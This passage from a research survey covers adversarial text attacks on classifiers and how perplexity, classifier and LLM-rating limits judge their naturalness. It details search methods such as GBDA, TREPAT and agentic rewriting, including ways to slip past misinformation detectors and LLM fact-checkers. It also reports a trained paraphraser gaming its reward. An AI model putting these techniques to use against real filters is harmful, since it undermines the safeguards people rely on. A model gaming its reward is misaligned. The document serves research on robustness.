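The language model first scores a 13-word window containing the original word and the six words on each side. It then scores the same window with w replacing the original word. If the scores use natural logarithms, the rule accepts w when the new window is at most e^5 ≈ 148 times less likely than the old one.

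The six words before the change have the same probability in both windows, so they cancel. The difference comes only from the changed word and its effect on the six words that follow. Suppose w is 20 times less likely than the original word in that position and makes the next six words jointly 5 times less likely. The window is then 100 times less likely, a drop of 4.6 in log probability, and w passes. If w instead made the next six words 10 times less likely, the drop would be 5.3 and w would fail.

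The width of the window affects which errors the score can detect. GeneticAttack used only one word of context on each side because its language model was slow. In "The actors in this film were superb", changing "were" to "was" leaves the three-word window "film was superb", which is normal English. A radius of six includes "actors", the plural subject that "was" doesn't agree with.

Because the rule refers only to the original text, each position has a fixed list of substitutes, and the allowed set contains every combination of them. The median IMDB review had 10^31 allowed versions. This makes the set easy to define, which matters for proofs of robustness, and the model has to score each substitute only once. But the model never scores the combinations. Ten substitutions that each make the text 4 nats less likely may together make it about 40 nats less likely, and the rule allows this.

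Some of the altered text is poor English. In examples from Jia and colleagues, "The three leads were all good actors" becomes "The three leads was all good actors". Another review already had a word missing, in "I can't even count how times I've seen it", and the attack changed "how times" to "how period". The missing word probably made this change easier, because a relative rule requires only that the new window not be much worse than the old one, and so allows worse text where the original is already odd.

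A drop of 5 nats can also have two causes, because a word's probability depends on both how well it fits and how common it is. The rule may therefore reject a rare but exact synonym and accept a common word that fits badly. Kauf and Ivanova (2023) mention in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* that the number of available synonyms also affects the score, since words like "computer" and "laptop" share the probability between them.

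Jia and colleagues applied the likelihood rule only when testing. They trained their classifiers against all the neighbours, including those the rule would exclude, to keep the classifiers from adapting to one particular language model.

### Scores from masked models

BERT learned to fill in blanks using the words on both sides, so the chain rule does not apply to it. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, use a substitute. They hide one token at a time, record the log probability that BERT gives to the hidden token, and add up the results:

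pseudo-log-likelihood = Σ log p(t_i | all the other tokens)

Pseudo-perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token, as with ordinary perplexity. A 20-token sentence needs 20 runs of the model, which adds up to a lot of computation when an attack has to check hundreds of candidates. Salazar and colleagues also trained a version that estimates the sum of the log-probabilities in one run.

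The two-sided context helps in judging substitutions. A left-to-right model scores each word using only the words before it, so it gives low probabilities to opening words. With pseudo-log-likelihood, word scores are more even across the sentence. Salazar and colleagues tested both kinds of score on BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 sentence pairs that each test one point of grammar. BERT and its successor RoBERTa scored the correct sentence higher up to 3.9 percentage points more often than GPT-2 did.

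However, the method inflates the scores of words that the tokenizer splits. BERT's tokenizer cuts "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", and each piece is easy to guess when the other two are visible, even if the word is unexpected. Kauf and Ivanova found that this reversed the normal effect of length in their test sentences, so that sentences with more tokens tended to get better scores. To correct this, they also hide the later pieces of the same word when scoring each piece. This raised RoBERTa's score on BLiMP from 85.4 to 86.7, and BERT's from 84.2 to 84.7.

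Misspelling a word often makes the tokenizer split it into pieces too. An uncorrected pseudo-perplexity may therefore understate how unnatural typos are, though Kauf and Ivanova's examples are real words. A pseudo-log-likelihood is also not the logarithm of a sentence's probability, so δ = 5 would not mean the same with BERT as it does in Jia and colleagues' rule.

### Classifiers trained to recognise unnatural text

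Another approach is to train a classifier on labelled examples of good and bad text. Roth and colleagues use such a classifier to require a probability of at least 0.5 that a paraphrase is acceptable English. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, trained BERT to tell original texts from the output of four attacks, then required every adversarial example to have a probability below 0.5 of having been altered.

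This classifier rejected changes that other constraints had missed. In one example, an attack changed "couldn't have done any better" to "couldn't have done any best". The sentence encoder gave a similarity of 85.2%, the attack had changed only 4.8% of the words, and the grammar checker found no new errors, but the classifier gave a 97.6% probability that the text had been altered.

With the new limit, attacks on BERT succeeded much less often:

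| Attack | MR, without the limit | MR, with it | IMDB, without the limit | IMDB, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 82.3% | 8.9% | 74.5% | 28.6% |
| TextFooler (synonyms from word vectors) | 80.4% | 39.8% | 86.6% | 41.9% |
| BertAttack (words proposed by BERT) | 84.7% | 15.4% | 87.4% | 18.2% |

The limit reduced BertAttack's success much more than TextFooler's, even though BertAttack chooses words that are likely in the sentence according to BERT and so should produce more natural text. One possible reason is that the classifier, which was trained on examples from all three attacks in the table, learned patterns specific to each attack as well as general signs of unnatural writing. Wang, Bao and colleagues also found high accuracy on attacks that were not in its training data, but those attacks made the same broad kinds of change, such as typos and synonym swaps.

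The threshold of 0.5 matters little here because the classifier gave nearly every text a probability below 0.1 or above 0.9. This makes the limit easy to apply, but its probabilities don't provide a useful scale of naturalness between the extremes. A language model gives a graded score and needs no examples of attacks.

### A typo, an antonym and the meaning of a low score

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, use three sentences to show what perplexity leaves out. The figures come from GPT-2:

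- "This film is good" has a perplexity of 136.60.
- "This film is bad" has a perplexity of 237.38.
- "This film is goodd" has a perplexity of 1044.97.

The typo scores worst even though it keeps the meaning, and the sentence with the opposite meaning scores much better. A perplexity ceiling of 300 would accept "bad" and reject "goodd". A limit of 5 nats on the drop in log-probability would do the same, because the change to "bad" lowers the sentence's total log-probability by about 2 nats and the change to "goodd" lowers it by at least 6, however the tokenizer splits it. Jia and colleagues' rule avoids accepting "bad" only because the counter-fitted vectors should already have excluded it from the candidates.

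Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that perplexity is a poor measure of whether an adversarial example is imperceptible. They have an interest in this conclusion, since they propose Charmer, an attack that inserts, deletes and replaces characters. On short film reviews, Charmer's texts had an average perplexity of 569, compared with 335 for TextGrad, an attack that replaces whole tokens. But their example is sound regardless of which attack is better.

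Their results also show dilution. They remark that token attacks generally produce lower perplexities than character attacks. This holds on the short reviews, where even TextFooler's average of 539 is slightly below Charmer's, but on the longer news texts Charmer's average is lower, at 161 against TextFooler's 334. Charmer changed about four characters per news text, which left most of the text around its typos intact, while TextFooler changed 53.

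The example is less damaging to perplexity when perplexity is one of several limits. "Goodd" looks wrong and a reader might well notice it, so a high score is reasonable if the attacker wants to avoid suspicion. The score is misleading only if it is also used to measure meaning. For this reason, *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026), which deals with systems that transmit the meaning of a message rather than its exact wording, recommends perplexity as a supporting measure. Perplexity can reveal garbled text without a reference copy, but fluent text may still be wrong. In an attack, a meaning limit would exclude "bad" and a perplexity limit would exclude "clever smithereens". An insult with a typo is still an insult, so whether to exclude "goodd" depends on the attacker's aim.

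Perplexity should perhaps have a lower limit as well as an upper one, since people don't always write the most predictable words. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) compares models that rewrite AI-generated text in a human style. Measured with GPT-2, human text had a perplexity of 23.69, the output of two small models had 26.69 and 27.15, and the output of Mistral-7B, a larger model, had 9.03. If lower perplexity always meant more natural text, Mistral's output would be more natural than the human text. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) treats perplexity as a good sign of fluency when it is both low and close to the value for human text.

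Repetition produces even lower values. When Wang, Deng and colleagues repeated the last ten tokens of each Wikipedia text 12 times, average perplexity fell from 412 to 4.84, and no text scored worse. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports the same weakness in a newer, much larger model, OLMo2-13B. In a small set of sample texts, a string of repetitions had one of the lowest perplexities, while a short, well-formed text that used "carrot" to describe a sound had the highest.

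One solution combines perplexity with a measure of variety. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) divides the square of a diversity score by the logarithm of perplexity. The diversity score is based on the share of distinct adjacent word pairs. If 90% of the pairs are distinct and perplexity is 50, the result is 0.21. A repetitive text with 30% distinct pairs and a perplexity of 5 scores 0.06. This corrects for repetition, but "This film is bad" still scores higher than "This film is goodd", because neither sentence repeats a pair and only perplexity separates them.

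### Why figures from different papers don't compare

"GPT-2 perplexity" can refer to several models. Wang, Bao and colleagues describe the small version as the usual choice in research on attacks, Wang, Deng and colleagues use the large one, and Kauf and Ivanova use the medium one. These models assign different probabilities to the same sentence. Software also differs in whether it adds a marker at the start of the text. Without a marker, the model has no context for predicting the first token, so the average for a four-token sentence may cover only three tokens.

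Perplexities from different model families can also differ because of the tokenizer. Suppose two models both give a text a log-likelihood of −800, but one splits it into 200 tokens and the other into 250. The first model's perplexity is 54.6 and the second's is 24.5. Salazar and colleagues caution that pseudo-perplexities are comparable only between models with the same token vocabulary, and suggest dividing by the number of words rather than tokens to reduce the problem.

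*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) recommends dividing by the number of words or bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. One such measure is bits per byte, the text's total negative log probability in base 2 divided by its number of bytes. Both models in the example above would get the same score on this measure.

This removes one source of error, but *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that the result still depends on the tokenizer, even for untrained models that give every token the same probability. With a larger vocabulary, such a model needs more bits for each token but fewer tokens for the same text, and the two effects don't cancel out. On English web text, the untrained models had the lowest bits per byte with a vocabulary of about 24,000. Two published tokenizers with 200,000 tokens each differed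 by 0.88 bits per byte on the same English text.

Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no measure can have all three desirable properties: giving the best score only to the true probabilities, giving equal scores to equal predictions, and giving equal scores to all untrained models. Bits per byte lacks the third, so a threshold for limiting adversarial text that was chosen for one model must be recalibrated for another, even after conversion to bytes.

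A text's genre can affect its perplexity as much as the choice of model does. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) used Llama-2-7B to score unaltered passages and found an average perplexity of 13.3 for passages from HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and 20.1 for financial texts. Scores for the financial texts also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13.9. A perplexity ceiling that suits the HotpotQA passages would probably reject many unaltered financial texts.

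A smaller language model trained on the right kind of text can do better than a more general one. Salazar and colleagues used language models to choose among a speech recogniser's candidate transcripts of audiobooks. On the clearer recordings, the word error rate was 4.79% with a BERT model trained only on text from the audiobook collection, which has no capital letters or punctuation. It was 5.05% with the large version of RoBERTa, which was trained on far more text of other kinds.

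Small formatting details also change perplexity. When Wang, Deng and colleagues removed only the final punctuation mark from their Wikipedia texts, average perplexity rose from 169 to 280. Removing all punctuation raised it to 690. The film reviews in MR, which have lower-case letters and spaces around punctuation, would therefore have unusual perplexities even before an attack.

A few extreme values can dominate an average perplexity. The average of 169 and the earlier average of 412 come from the same model and the same Wikipedia collection, but from different selections of texts. When Wang, Deng and colleagues repeated the last token of each text once, the average fell from 412 to 235, even though perplexity rose for 70% of the texts. A median, or an average of the log perplexities, would be less sensitive to extreme values.

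Attacks also introduce a selection effect, because an attack that succeeds only on easy texts may not need to make awkward changes. In Abad Rocamora and colleagues' tests on news, the attack with the lowest average perplexity, 78, succeeded on only 17% of texts, while Charmer succeeded on 98.5%.

A more reliable comparison would score all the original and changed texts with the same model and report the change for each pair. If several models are necessary, rescaling their scores helps. *Ask a Local* (2025), which compares models to find false statements in AI-generated answers, adjusts each model's word scores so that the scores for the user's question have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It leaves up to five opening tokens out of this calculation because their perplexities are often high. Rescaling against ordinary texts of the right genre could similarly put naturalness scores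 on a common scale, although two models could still give high oddness scores to different words.

### Asking a language model for a rating

Some recent studies ask a large language model to rate the text. *SentAttack* (2026), an attack on search systems that find documents by comparing vectors, uses a GPT model to rate the fluency of each adversarial text from 1 to 5. A 3 means the text is understandable but somewhat awkward. The model is instructed to consider only fluency and readability, and to ignore meaning and whether the text is an attack. The rating therefore can't replace a limit on changes in meaning, and it doesn't directly measure how suspicious the text looks.

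The same study also scores how plausibly one sentence follows another. On a collection of web documents, natural texts averaged 0.82, and adversarial texts from a mixture of difficulty levels averaged 0.81. Such a score can detect a fluent but out-of-place sentence, which perplexity may miss when the sentence is a small part of a long document.

A rating on a described scale is easier to interpret than a perplexity of 137, and it does not have to penalise a text for being short or using a rare word. But a five-point scale is too coarse to rank hundreds of similar candidates, and each rating requires a call to a large model. Ratings also depend on the model and the wording of the instructions, so a 4 in one study may not equal a 4 in another. A likelihood score is therefore the more practical constraint for an attack that checks every substitution, though a rating could be used to check the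 finished text.

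## How attacks search for text that stays within the limits

An attack can use a reference language model to remove bad substitutions after proposing them, to generate the substitutions, or to add a penalty to the score it optimizes. This choice determines whether unlikely text is ruled out or only penalized. It also affects which rewordings the attack can produce and how many queries it needs.

### Filtering the words in a genetic search

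GeneticAttack, which Moustafa Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018, proposes words first and filters them afterwards. Its search is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and improves it over several generations:

1. Copy the original text many times and change a word in each copy.
2. Query the classifier with every copy. The closer a copy brings the classifier to the wrong label, the higher its fitness.
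3. Pick pairs of copies at random, favouring the fitter ones, and combine each pair into a new text that takes each word from one parent or the other.
4. Change one more word in each new text, using a close neighbour in the word vectors.
5. Return to step 2 until the classifier makes a mistake or the attack reaches its limit on generations.

The naturalness limit applies whenever the attack changes a word. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026), a language model trained on a billion words of text excludes candidate words that don't fit the surrounding context. This is a hard limit, because the attack can't use an excluded word however much it would confuse the classifier. But the filter checks one word at a time, so when step 3 mixes two parents, a word that passed next to one neighbour can end up next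 to another.

Genetic search needs many queries because it runs the classifier on every text in every generation. In the comparison by Morris's group, it used thousands of queries per review. Genetic search also only replaces one word with another, so it could turn "discontent" into "unease" but not "is resulting in" into "has caused".

### Proposing only likely words

BAE, a 2020 attack by Siddhant Garg and Goutham Ramakrishnan, uses a language model to generate the candidates. It hides a word, uses BERT to predict the missing word, and tries the most likely predictions as replacements. It can also insert words. BERT-Attack, from the same year, leaves the original word visible, so that word influences BERT's predictions. CLARE, a similar attack, can also merge neighbouring words, so the new text may be shorter than the original.

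An attack can only use words from its list of candidates, but it usually selects those candidates by rank rather than probability. If it takes BERT's 50 highest-ranked suggestions at every position, it gets 50 even where only three words make sense. The list also doesn't limit the perplexity of the finished text.

A likely word can also change the meaning of the text. Singh and colleagues give the example of a film review that listed passion, melodrama, sorrow, laughter and tears. BAE changed "melodrama" to "shame", "sorrow" to "humor" and "tears" to "greed". The replacements fit the grammar of the list but do not preserve the original meanings. Attacks of this kind therefore depend heavily on a separate check of meaning.

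The strictness of that check probably explains a large disagreement about BAE. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) reports that BAE cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on AG News, a collection of short news texts, from 95.1% to 13.0%. Singh and colleagues (2026), who also took their BERT classifier from the TextAttack library, found that BAE cut its accuracy only from 95.14% to 81.55%. The altered texts had an average sentence-encoder similarity of 0.75 in the 2021 test and 0.93 in the 2026 test. BAE used 419 queries per text in 2021 and 123 in 2026, which also suggests that it had far fewer candidates to try in the second test.

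*TEXTGRAD* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) compared several attacks, letting each change up to 25% of the words. On SST-2, a set of short film reviews, the version of BAE that only replaces words produced texts with an average perplexity of 287, compared with 431 for TextFooler. Its success rate was also slightly higher, at 86.6% against 82.8%. BERT-Attack, which also uses a masked model, had an average perplexity of 411, so using a masked model did not guarantee a large improvement. On AG News, BAE's average perplexity was higher than TextFooler's, at 519 against 487.

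Like TextFooler, many of these attacks begin by deleting each word in turn and querying the classifier after each deletion. This requires 43 queries for a 43-word news text and 700 for a 700-word article before the attack tries any replacements.

### Penalising unlikely text during optimisation

GBDA, the attack that Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues introduced, makes naturalness part of a single quantity that the attack minimises. It doesn't edit one text step by step. Instead, it adjusts a table Θ with a row for every position in the text and a column for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns each row into probabilities that add up to 1, and sampling one token per position then gives a complete text. The attack looks for a table whose samples fool the classifier, by minimising

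L(Θ) = E[margin loss] + λ_lm × negative log-likelihood + λ_sim × dissimilarity

where E is the average over random samples. The margin loss is

max(score of the correct class − highest score of any other class + κ, 0)

Suppose κ is 5, the correct class scores 6 and the best wrong class scores 2. The loss is then 9. It reaches zero once the wrong class leads by 5, and after that only the other two terms, dissimilarity and negative log-likelihood, influence the text. The dissimilarity is 1 minus BERTScore. The negative log-likelihood comes from a reference language model and is summed over all the tokens, so an odd word counts in full however long the text is, as in Jia and colleagues' likelihood rule.

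GBDA is a white-box attack that relies on gradients, but a gradient needs something that can change gradually, and a text has either "good" or "fine" in a given position with nothing in between. GBDA gets around this by feeding the classifier blends of tokens. Each token has a vector, so a position that is 90% "good" and 10% "fine" gets 0.9 times the first vector plus 0.1 times the second. The weight of token j at position i is

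exp((Θ_ij + g_ij) / T) / Σ_v exp((Θ_iv + g_iv) / T)

where the g terms are random numbers from the Gumbel distribution. With that distribution, the token with the highest Θ + g follows the softmax probabilities exactly, so the noise imitates sampling. The temperature T controls how blended the result is. As T approaches zero, one token gets nearly all the weight and the blend becomes an ordinary text. The same blends go through the language model and the similarity measure, which makes the whole loss differentiable.

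Every entry in the table starts at zero, except the original token's entry at each position, which starts at 12 or 15. With BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, this gives the original token a probability of about 84% or 99%. The attack then makes 100 adjustments, each using ten samples, and draws up to 100 real texts, stopping when one fools the classifier. The whole process takes about 20 seconds per example.

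GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News from 95.1% to 2.5%, with an average sentence-encoder similarity of 0.82. On IMDB, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 3.0%, with a similarity of 0.92. But every limit in the formula is soft, and Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues checked only that the classifier got the final text wrong. In one example, the European Commission's talks with Turkey became talks between a "eurozone Union" and Barcelona. In another, the attack changed "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration" to "There is varying assigned value". The original contradicts the sentence it is paired with, but the changed sentence arguably follows from it, so the classifier may have been right to change its answer. The drop to 2.5% on AG News therefore overstates how often GBDA found a valid adversarial example.

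Without the likelihood term, the news text about Turkey contained non-words such as "accessrage". But a penalty can't guarantee natural text. In Hou and colleagues' tests, GBDA's texts had an average perplexity of 314 on SST-2, slightly worse than BAE's 287. On a task about whether a sentence answers a question, GBDA averaged 1,473 and BAE 324.

GBDA can't insert or delete tokens, because the table has a fixed number of rows. It also needs a language model that uses the same tokens as the classifier, so Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues had to train one for BERT. Converting the samples to text can also change their tokens. For example, the attack may produce "jui" and "cy", but the classifier's software then splits "juicy" into "juic" and "y". This affected only about 2% of tokens and made little difference to the results.

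An attacker without access to the target's internals can optimise the table on one model and try samples from it on another. GBDA used tables optimised on GPT-2 to cut BERT's accuracy on AG News to 8.8%, with 107 queries per text and only the labels that BERT returned, but similarity fell to 0.69. A larger λ_sim made the changes less aggressive, but the attacker needed more queries to reach the same accuracy.

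Hou and colleagues' TextGrad combines a penalty with hard limits. A masked model supplies a fixed list of candidates for each position, and the attack may change only a set number of positions. Gradients then help to choose both the positions and the words. The penalty compares how well each new token fits the sentence with how well the original did:

penalty = Σ over changed positions of (masked-model loss of the new token − masked-model loss of the original)

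The masked-model loss is the negative log-probability of a token given its context, so an unlikely word raises the penalty. TextGrad succeeded against BERT on 93.5% of SST-2 texts, with an average perplexity of 266. It did better than GBDA on both measures and was about three times as fast. It shares GBDA's main restriction, which is that it can only replace tokens, not add or remove them.

### Staying close to a paraphrasing model

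Roth and colleagues trained a generator that writes the whole adversarial text. They began with T5, a language model already trained to paraphrase, and used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high reward. The reward for a paraphrase x′ of a text x with correct label y is

r(x, x′) = max(0, min(α, η × δ × V)), with V = f(x)_y − f(x′)_y

Here f(x)_y is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, and V measures how far the paraphrase has lowered it. The multiplier η scales the reward, and α caps it. δ is 1 if the paraphrase passes all the constraints and 0 if it fails any, so a paraphrase that contradicts the original gets no reward even if it fools the classifier.

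This alone would let the model drift away from normal English wherever the automatic tests have gaps. Roth and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the original paraphraser:

R(x, x′) = r(x, x′) − b(x) − β × D_KL

D_KL = E[log π(x′ | x) − log ρ(x′ | x)]

In these formulas, π is the model in training, ρ is the original paraphraser, and b(x) is the average reward of recent paraphrases of the same text. Because b(x) is subtracted, training makes a paraphrase more likely only if its reward is above that average. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much more probable π makes its own outputs than ρ does. Roth and colleagues divide the log-probabilities by the length of the text. If π gives a paraphrase an average log-probability of −0.5 per token and ρ gives it −2.5, the difference is 2 nats per token, which would lower the reward by 0.2 with a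 β of 0.1.

The KL penalty is a soft limit on naturalness. Unlike a limit on perplexity, it does not penalize a rare word if the original paraphraser would have been just as likely to use it for that sentence. The penalty also discourages changes of subject, because the probability ρ gives a paraphrase depends on the original text.

The model still learned to exploit its reward during training. Some paraphrases added telephone numbers, switched to French for a few words or stopped mid-sentence. Others used double negatives, as in a film that "fails to fail" to hit its mark.

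With 48 paraphrases per text, the best trained paraphrasers succeeded on 85.5% of short film reviews and 88.1% of financial news fragments. These figures come from the paper's tables, while its running text gives 61.9% and 82.0%. Before training, the same paraphraser succeeded on 14.5% and 11.3%. Under the same constraints on the film reviews, TextFooler succeeded on 67.7% with 52 queries, a genetic search on 86.9% with 512, and a search that took its candidates from a language model on 93.9% with 976.

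Training takes additional queries beyond the 48. In every round, Roth and colleagues generated one paraphrase of each training text for learning and another 48 to update the average reward, so 1,000 training texts would need about 49,000 queries per round. The method also needs the classifier's scores, and they tested it mainly on texts of up to 32 tokens. It can reorder, insert and delete words freely, which makes meaning harder to control. Human judges found that only 59% of the financial examples they checked kept their original label.

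Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, use a similar KL penalty with a weight of 0.2, but set only a soft limit on changes in meaning during training. Half of the reward is 1 minus the probability of the correct label, and the other half is a score for how far the original and the paraphrase imply each other. A paraphrase that lowers the correct label's probability to 0.05 but has an implication score of only 0.2 gets a reward of 0.575. One that lowers the probability to 0.4 with a score of 0.5 gets 0.55, so the reward can favour the paraphrase that changes the meaning more. Kassem and Saad later discard samples with an implication score below 0.5, when choosing texts to train a more robust classifier.

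### Rewriting with a large language model

A large language model can paraphrase without any training on the target. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, used this ability to build TREPAT, which works as follows:

1. Split the text into sentences or shorter phrases.
2. Have a language model rephrase each piece in several ways.
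3. Compare each rephrasing with the original and break it down into separate changes.
4. Apply the changes in different combinations, query the classifier with each new version, and keep the five versions that lower the correct label's score the most.
5. Continue from those five until the label changes or the queries run out. If the changes run out first, rephrase the best version so far.

In one example, the model rewrote "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease". Step 3 splits this rewrite into three changes, which the attack can use separately. One of them replaces "is resulting in" with "has caused". Neither GeneticAttack nor GBDA can replace three words with two.

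TREPAT does not allow a change to affect more than two-thirds of a piece or one-third of the whole text. It sets no numerical limit on naturalness and relies on the language model to write well. But a fluent rewrite can become awkward when the attack uses only some of its changes, and phrases such as "belief beliefs" appeared in the results. In a comparison by two linguists, TREPAT's texts seemed more natural than those of word-swapping attacks on three of four tasks, usually by a small margin.

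Przybyła and colleagues allowed 50 queries per text because they estimate that social media sites accept 10 to 100 posts a day from one user. The table shows the share of texts for which each attack changed a BERT classifier's answer. It also includes a simpler version of TREPAT that submits whole rewrites without breaking them down.

| Task | Average words | BERT-Attack | TREPAT, whole rewrites | TREPAT, separate changes |
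|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda in single sentences | 24 | 34.6% | 56.3% | 38.7% |
| False claims, with evidence | 41 | 30.9% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Rumours in Twitter threads | 320 | 5.3% | 17.1% | 14.2% |
| One-sided news articles | 709 | 0% | 30.0% | 18.5% |

BERT-Attack failed on every news article because it ran out of queries while testing which words mattered. Rewriting the whole text fooled the classifier more often than making separate changes, but it changed the meaning more. On false claims, whole rewrites had an average score of 0.73 for similarity of meaning, compared with 0.82 for separate changes. The choice of language model made little difference among the six that Przybyła and colleagues tried, which ranged from 1 billion to 9 billion parameters.

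TREPAT discards changes that only add or only delete words, since these often occur when the language model moves a phrase elsewhere. Language models also tend to replace crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms that don't suit the text, which is a drawback when the subject is inflammatory. The search needs the classifier's score, a requirement Przybyła and colleagues kept deliberately because a company testing its own filter has access to the scores, which an outside attacker usually lacks.

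A more recent attack needs no scores and checks its results more strictly. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) use one language-model agent to rewrite a claim and another to revise the first one's instructions after each failure. The limits are hard, since a rewrite counts only if it passes a similarity threshold, keeps the central assertion and reads coherently. Using ten queries and only true-or-false answers, the attack succeeded on 19.95% to 40.34% of claims against three modern fact-checking systems that use large language models, and on 97.02% against an older system. Word- and character-level attacks succeeded on at most 3.90% of claims against the modern systems, but these attacks need scores, so they had to choose their changes using a substitute model.

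### LBA, GAversary and RL-ATTACK

Three other attacks from 2026 replace words or tokens instead of rewriting sentences. LBA, by Guo, Zhong and colleagues, uses only the classifier's labels. It begins by replacing words with random synonyms until the label changes, then restores some of the originals. From there it picks one of the changed positions at random and tries another synonym. Before spending a query, it estimates whether the new text is promising, using

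estimated value = importance of the position × quality of the text

A position's importance depends on how often changes there have fooled the classifier so far. LBA measures quality as a weighted sum of edits, similarity, grammar and perplexity, with perplexity weighted least. It compares the new text's value with the current text's, adjusts for similarity, and accepts or rejects the new text partly at random. It usually rejects poor candidates without querying the classifier, but sometimes accepts one, which helps it escape dead ends.

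The perplexity term as printed in the paper seems to be backwards, because it adds more to the quality score when the text is less natural. The term is the new text's increase in perplexity over the original, divided by the increase for the first adversarial version. If the original has a perplexity of 100 and the first adversarial version has 300, a candidate with 150 gets 0.25 and one with 300 gets 1. However, LBA's texts had lower perplexity than those of the other label-only attacks. With 100 queries on MR, LBA averaged 207 and the others between 229 and 371. The program may therefore use a corrected formula, or the other terms may outweigh this one.

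GAversary, by Singh and colleagues, uses genetic search again, but without the language-model filter. It chooses replacements using word vectors and the four words on either side, and has no minimum similarity or part-of-speech check. On MR, it fooled BERT more often than BAE did, reducing accuracy to 19.51% compared with 36.49% for BAE, but it changed 20.74% of the words compared with BAE's 13.73% and needed about twice as many queries. One of its texts contains "crying cascade over per screen". A language model would probably have rejected "per" there, and Singh and colleagues saw this mistake several times.

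*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with BERT, which can suggest likely words, and trains it to suggest words that fool a particular classifier. The reward is the fall in the probability of the correct label. Chen and colleagues also defined a reward for similarity, but gave it no weight in their tests on language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. There is also no KL penalty or grammar check, so nothing in the reward keeps the trained model close to normal English. In one example, the attack turned "people." into "peopleg" by replacing the full stop with a "g".

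All the results below use the Universal Sentence Encoder to measure similarity. Query figures are the maximum allowed for LBA and averages for the other two.

| Attack | Data and victim | Queries | Result | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBA | MR, BERT | 100 | 93.6% success | 0.87 | 207 |
| LBA | AG News, BERT | 200 | 86.0% success | 0.85 | 286 |
| LBA | MR, GPT-4o | 50 | 71.7% success | 0.79 | 308 |
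| GAversary | MR, BERT | 133 | 76.8% success | 0.84 | Not reported |
| GAversary | AG News, BERT | 218 | 23.1% success | 0.88 | Not reported |
| RL-ATTACK | SNLI, BERT | 13 | Accuracy of 2.0% | 0.65 | Not reported |
| RL-ATTACK | MNLI (matched), BERT | 15 | Accuracy of 0.9% | 0.70 | Not reported |

RL-ATTACK's low query count understates the queries it needs because it excludes those used in training. The same attack with an untrained BERT already cut accuracy to 5.7% on SNLI and 3.0% on MNLI, a similar task with more varied sources, so most of the effect came from the search and its loose limits rather than from learning about the target.

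None of these classification tests attacked a model close to the strongest ones of late 2026. GAversary attacked BERT and two older kinds of network, and RL-ATTACK attacked BERT. LBA's newest target was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, though the exact version listed in the paper is a smaller GPT-4o mini model. It was still harder to fool than BERT. With 50 queries on MR, LBA succeeded on 71.7% of reviews against GPT-4o and 90.7% against BERT, and it had to change 19.8% of the words for GPT-4o, compared with 14.0% for BERT. With 200 queries on Yelp, it succeeded on 50.7% of reviews against GPT-4o and 97.1% against BERT.

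### Trading success, naturalness and queries

Attackers can usually raise the success rate by accepting a worse text. When Hou and colleagues let TextGrad change up to 5% of the words in each SST-2 review, it succeeded on 31.6% of the reviews. Its success rate rose to 77.7% with a 15% cap and 93.5% with a 25% cap. TextFooler's rose from 14.6% with the 5% cap to 82.8% with the 25% cap.

More queries can improve an attack's success rate and the quality of its texts, but the benefit depends on the search method. LeapAttack's success rate on MR rose from 90.7% with 50 queries to 94.6% with 150, while the average perplexity of its texts fell from 325 to 217. LBA had the same success rates because it starts from the same random rewrites, but the average perplexity of its texts fell only from 209 to 194. LBA's texts with 50 queries had lower perplexity than LeapAttack's with 150, but they were slightly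 less similar to the originals and contained slightly more new grammatical errors.

Training an attack in advance means making many of its queries during training. This suits a company testing its own classifier, or an attacker with a copy of the target. Someone probing an email filter from outside would have to send tens of thousands of messages before the 48-query attack was ready, and the filter's operator could change the model in the meantime. For that attacker, ten rewrites by an ordinary language model may be more practical, even with a success rate of 20% to 40%.

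## Whether human readers agree with the automatic measures

An automatic limit is only useful if it accepts and rejects roughly the same texts as a human reader would. To find out, researchers can ask people four questions about a changed text:

- Is the label still right? For a film review, is it favourable or unfavourable?
- Does the text mean the same as the original?
- Does it look as if a computer altered it?
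- Which words are new?

A changed text may look natural to readers even if its original label no longer fits. Changing "good" to "bad" leaves a review looking normal but makes its label wrong, while "clever smithereens" looks odd but keeps the label correct. Readers need to see the original only when they judge whether the meaning has been preserved.

### How the question affects the answer

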